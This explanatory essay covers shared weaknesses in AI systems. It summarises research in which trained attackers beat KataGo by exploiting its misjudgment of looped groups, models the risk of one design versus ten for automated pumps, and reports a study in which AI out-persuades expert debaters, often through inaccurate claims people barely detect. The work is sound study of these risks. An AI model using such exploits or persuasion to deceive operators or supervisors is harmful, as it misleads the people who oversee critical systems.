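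Independent opinions from several doctors take time and money. To reduce both, Zöller and colleagues suggest that one doctor and a group of models each make a diagnosis, with a second doctor joining only if they disagree or the first doctor is unsure. This saves work on easy cases, but if the first doctor is confident in a wrong diagnosis that the models share, no second doctor joins to catch it. If the first doctor reads the models' answer before making a diagnosis, there will be more of these shared errors and fewer disagreements to reveal them.

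## Go programs with a weakness that all their copies share

Doctors and models on a diagnostic panel share mistakes by accident, but an attacker can search for a shared mistake deliberately. In a monoculture, an attack that exploits one member's mistake may work against every member. The best-documented example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to enclose territory and capture each other's stones. Go programs have beaten top human players since 2016.

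### How a weak player beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network judges each position, and a search through possible continuations corrects some of the network's errors. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run the copy on any position but did not use its internal settings.

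Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained another attacker, using 14% of KataGo's training computing. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a level of search at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games (95% confidence interval about 58% to 84%).

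Amateurs can beat the attacker, which wins only because KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a loop. For most of a lost game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 99%, and it often collapsed just one move before KataGo lost the group. A supervisor who relied on that estimate would have had no time to step in.

People can learn the method too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. People already take advantage of cooperative machines, and these games show that they can also exploit one that is trying to win.

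### Other programs and later defences

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs that other teams had trained. But people who understood the weakness beat both of them, as well as the programs FineArt and Sai. The idea behind the attack therefore transferred much better than the attacker's exact play.

luigi, in *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum thread, quotes an explanation by KataGo's creator, David Wu. In Wu's simplified account, the network checks whether a group is safe by following its stones in every direction and counting the open points beside them. On a loop it never reaches an end, so it counts the same points repeatedly and judges the group too safe. The faulty rule works in more than 99.9% of natural positions, so self-play gives a program little reason to learn a better one. Wu had found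 the same trouble in ELF and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was already in use: KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the dangerous positions to its training. For the second, the researchers put a program through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. For the third, they built a program on a transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

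| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same version, another attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

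The 91% came from a new weakness, and all the other attackers used loops again. The defences still helped. The attacker that won 81% of games won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions per move, and defended programs rarely lost to attackers they had trained against. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. A developer can therefore fix a known weakness in every copy with relatively little computing, but the fix gives little protection against the next attacker.

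Because changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against opponents that choose moves the same way it does. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found that programs trained by self-play with five different methods, mostly on small card games, were also easy to disrupt, and that an attack developed against one also worked on others. However, the attacker in that study could remove some of its victim's available moves, which a Go player cannot do. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training against an attacker steadily made language models harder to mislead with planted instructions, so this defense can work better outside Go.

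### What has happened since

KataGo has continued to improve. Its website lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and the program now has a transformer version, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. Tseng and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect the transformer alone to remove the weakness.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly because its training includes many more examples of them. He still considers the weakness an unsolved research problem, because loops can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for examples to cover them all. A person usually understands the idea after seeing a few examples.

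In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin won by careful, ordinary play, but he had a two-stone head start in each game and five hours to think in the last one, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. So the best human player still needed help to win by ordinary means, although years earlier a much weaker player had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.

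A month later the former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing as if stupid, even after giving the programs nine stones. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which reports the remark, gives no games or win rates. Ke may have meant the method known since 2022, so his remark is only weak evidence that today's strongest versions remain easy to beat.

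### One design or ten

This kind of weakness is harmless in Go but could matter in equipment that people depend on. Suppose a thousand automated water pumps share one design, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone breaks it and disables them all. Now suppose the pumps are instead split evenly among ten independent designs, each with the same 1% annual chance of being broken.

The expected loss is 10 pumps a year in both cases (1,000 × 1%, or 10 × 100 × 1%). With ten designs instead of one, the chance of losing some pumps rises from 1% to about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), but the chance of losing all of them falls from 1% to 0.01¹⁰, which is negligible. The chance of losing 300 or more also falls, to about one in 9,000.

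A city that has 1,000 pumps and can manage with 900 should split them evenly among ten designs. It would then face a nuisance about once a decade, when one design fails, instead of a disaster once a century, when every pump fails. One design is better in a weakest-link system, where the first break does most of the damage, as when every unit stores the same medical records.

Many systems fall between these two cases. Suppose any break costs F, however many units it affects, and losing every unit costs a further C. The expected yearly costs are

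one design: 0.01 × (F + C)

ten designs: 0.096 × F

Ten designs are cheaper when C is more than about 8.6 times F. This assumes that each of the ten is as secure as a single design would be. If the same security team has to look after all ten and the yearly risk of each rises to 3%, the expected loss triples to 30 pumps, though losing every pump remains almost impossible.

A monoculture may also attract more attackers, because if breaking a design costs the same in both cases, they get ten times as many pumps for the money. With ten designs, the first break also gives the owners of the other nine a warning, and they may have time to look for the same fault.

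Ten designs may amount to fewer independent ones if their makers trained them in the same way. Suppose half of each design's 1% yearly risk comes from a fault that all ten share. Then each year there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker breaks all ten together, and each design has a separate 0.5% chance of failing alone.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Chance of some loss | Chance of losing all 1,000 |
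| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One design | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Ten independent designs | 10 | 9.6% | Negligible |
| Ten designs with half their risk shared | 10 | 5.4% | 0.5% |

The correlation between any two designs' failures is now about 0.5. By the earlier formula, ten such designs are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones. Using all ten only halves the chance of total loss.

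The Go programs fit this pattern, but how much risk they share depends on whether the attacker understands the weakness. Someone who had only the finished attacking program could rarely use it against both KataGo and Leela Zero, while someone who understood the weakness could attack both almost as if they were one design. An owner who tests ten products with one known attack could therefore greatly overestimate how independent they are.

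### How easily AI persuades people

Amateurs beat the program that defeated KataGo, so people do not share KataGo's blind spot. A person who runs some of the pumps therefore adds a kind of operator that no AI company trained. But an attacker who cannot find a similar blind spot in that person may still be able to persuade them to cooperate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a randomly assigned persuader, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral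 topic.

The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their past conversations.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
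| --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

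The AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it can send. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders made more inaccurate claims, so people may well not notice when an AI misleads them.

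However, the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policy. A pump operator has clearer reasons to refuse a stranger who asks them to open a valve, and the study did not test requests like that.

### Attacks on every copy and attacks on each person

Suppose that a thousand people each run one pump, and that each person has a 1% chance each year of being deceived by an attacker, independently of the others. The expected loss is again 10 pumps a year. Some loss is almost certain every year, but the chance of losing more than 30 pumps is below one in ten million. If AI persuasion tripled each person's risk, the average loss would rise to 30 pumps, but losing 100 would still be extremely unlikely. Better persuasion can therefore do a lot of harm without causing a collapse, as long as people fall for it independently.

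Cheap AI removes one practical obstacle to reaching everyone. A thousand ten-minute conversations would take one canvasser 167 hours and cost about £23,000 at the £140 an hour that the canvassers earned. AI could hold them all on the same afternoon.

An attacker may not need a different approach for each person, either. In the opinion experiments, the AI used the same general strategy with everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues divided the participants into 49 groups, and the AI was clearly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of them. Evidence on whether tailoring messages to individuals helps is mixed, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

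The same conversation does not affect everyone the same way. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. By contrast, the Go attacker won 97% of its games against undefended KataGo, and an attack that exploits a fault in shared software might work on every copy.

This variation protects people who each control one pump, but it may not protect a group that decides by majority vote. If an AI has a 45% chance of persuading each of a thousand voters, independently of the others, it wins a majority less than 0.1% of the time, but at 55% it wins more than 99.9% of the time. A large group can therefore seem very safe until the AI gets slightly better at persuasion.

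People are also still harder to reach than copies. The attacker needs access to each person and several minutes of their attention, and someone who becomes suspicious can warn the others. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But fading gives little protection if the attacker needs people to believe something for only an hour.

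People lose much of their independence if they all rely on the same source. False comments in a shared feed misled whole populations of AI traders, and an attacker who controlled the assistant that every operator consults could mislead all the operators at once.

A supervisor who can direct all thousand pumps gives an attacker another way to take them all, whereas a participant who runs one pump can lose only that one. If an attacker has a 2% chance of deceiving the supervisor, the yearly risk of losing every pump rises from 1% to about 3%, unless the supervisor also stops enough attacks on the software to compensate. Requiring two supervisors to agree would reduce the added risk to 0.04% if they judged independently, but would help much less if both had read the same persuasive message.

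Slowing the conversation would help a little, since the AI was no longer more persuasive than the best debaters at human speed. But it still matched them, so a supervisor would do better to check an unusual request through a separate channel, such as a phone call to someone they know.
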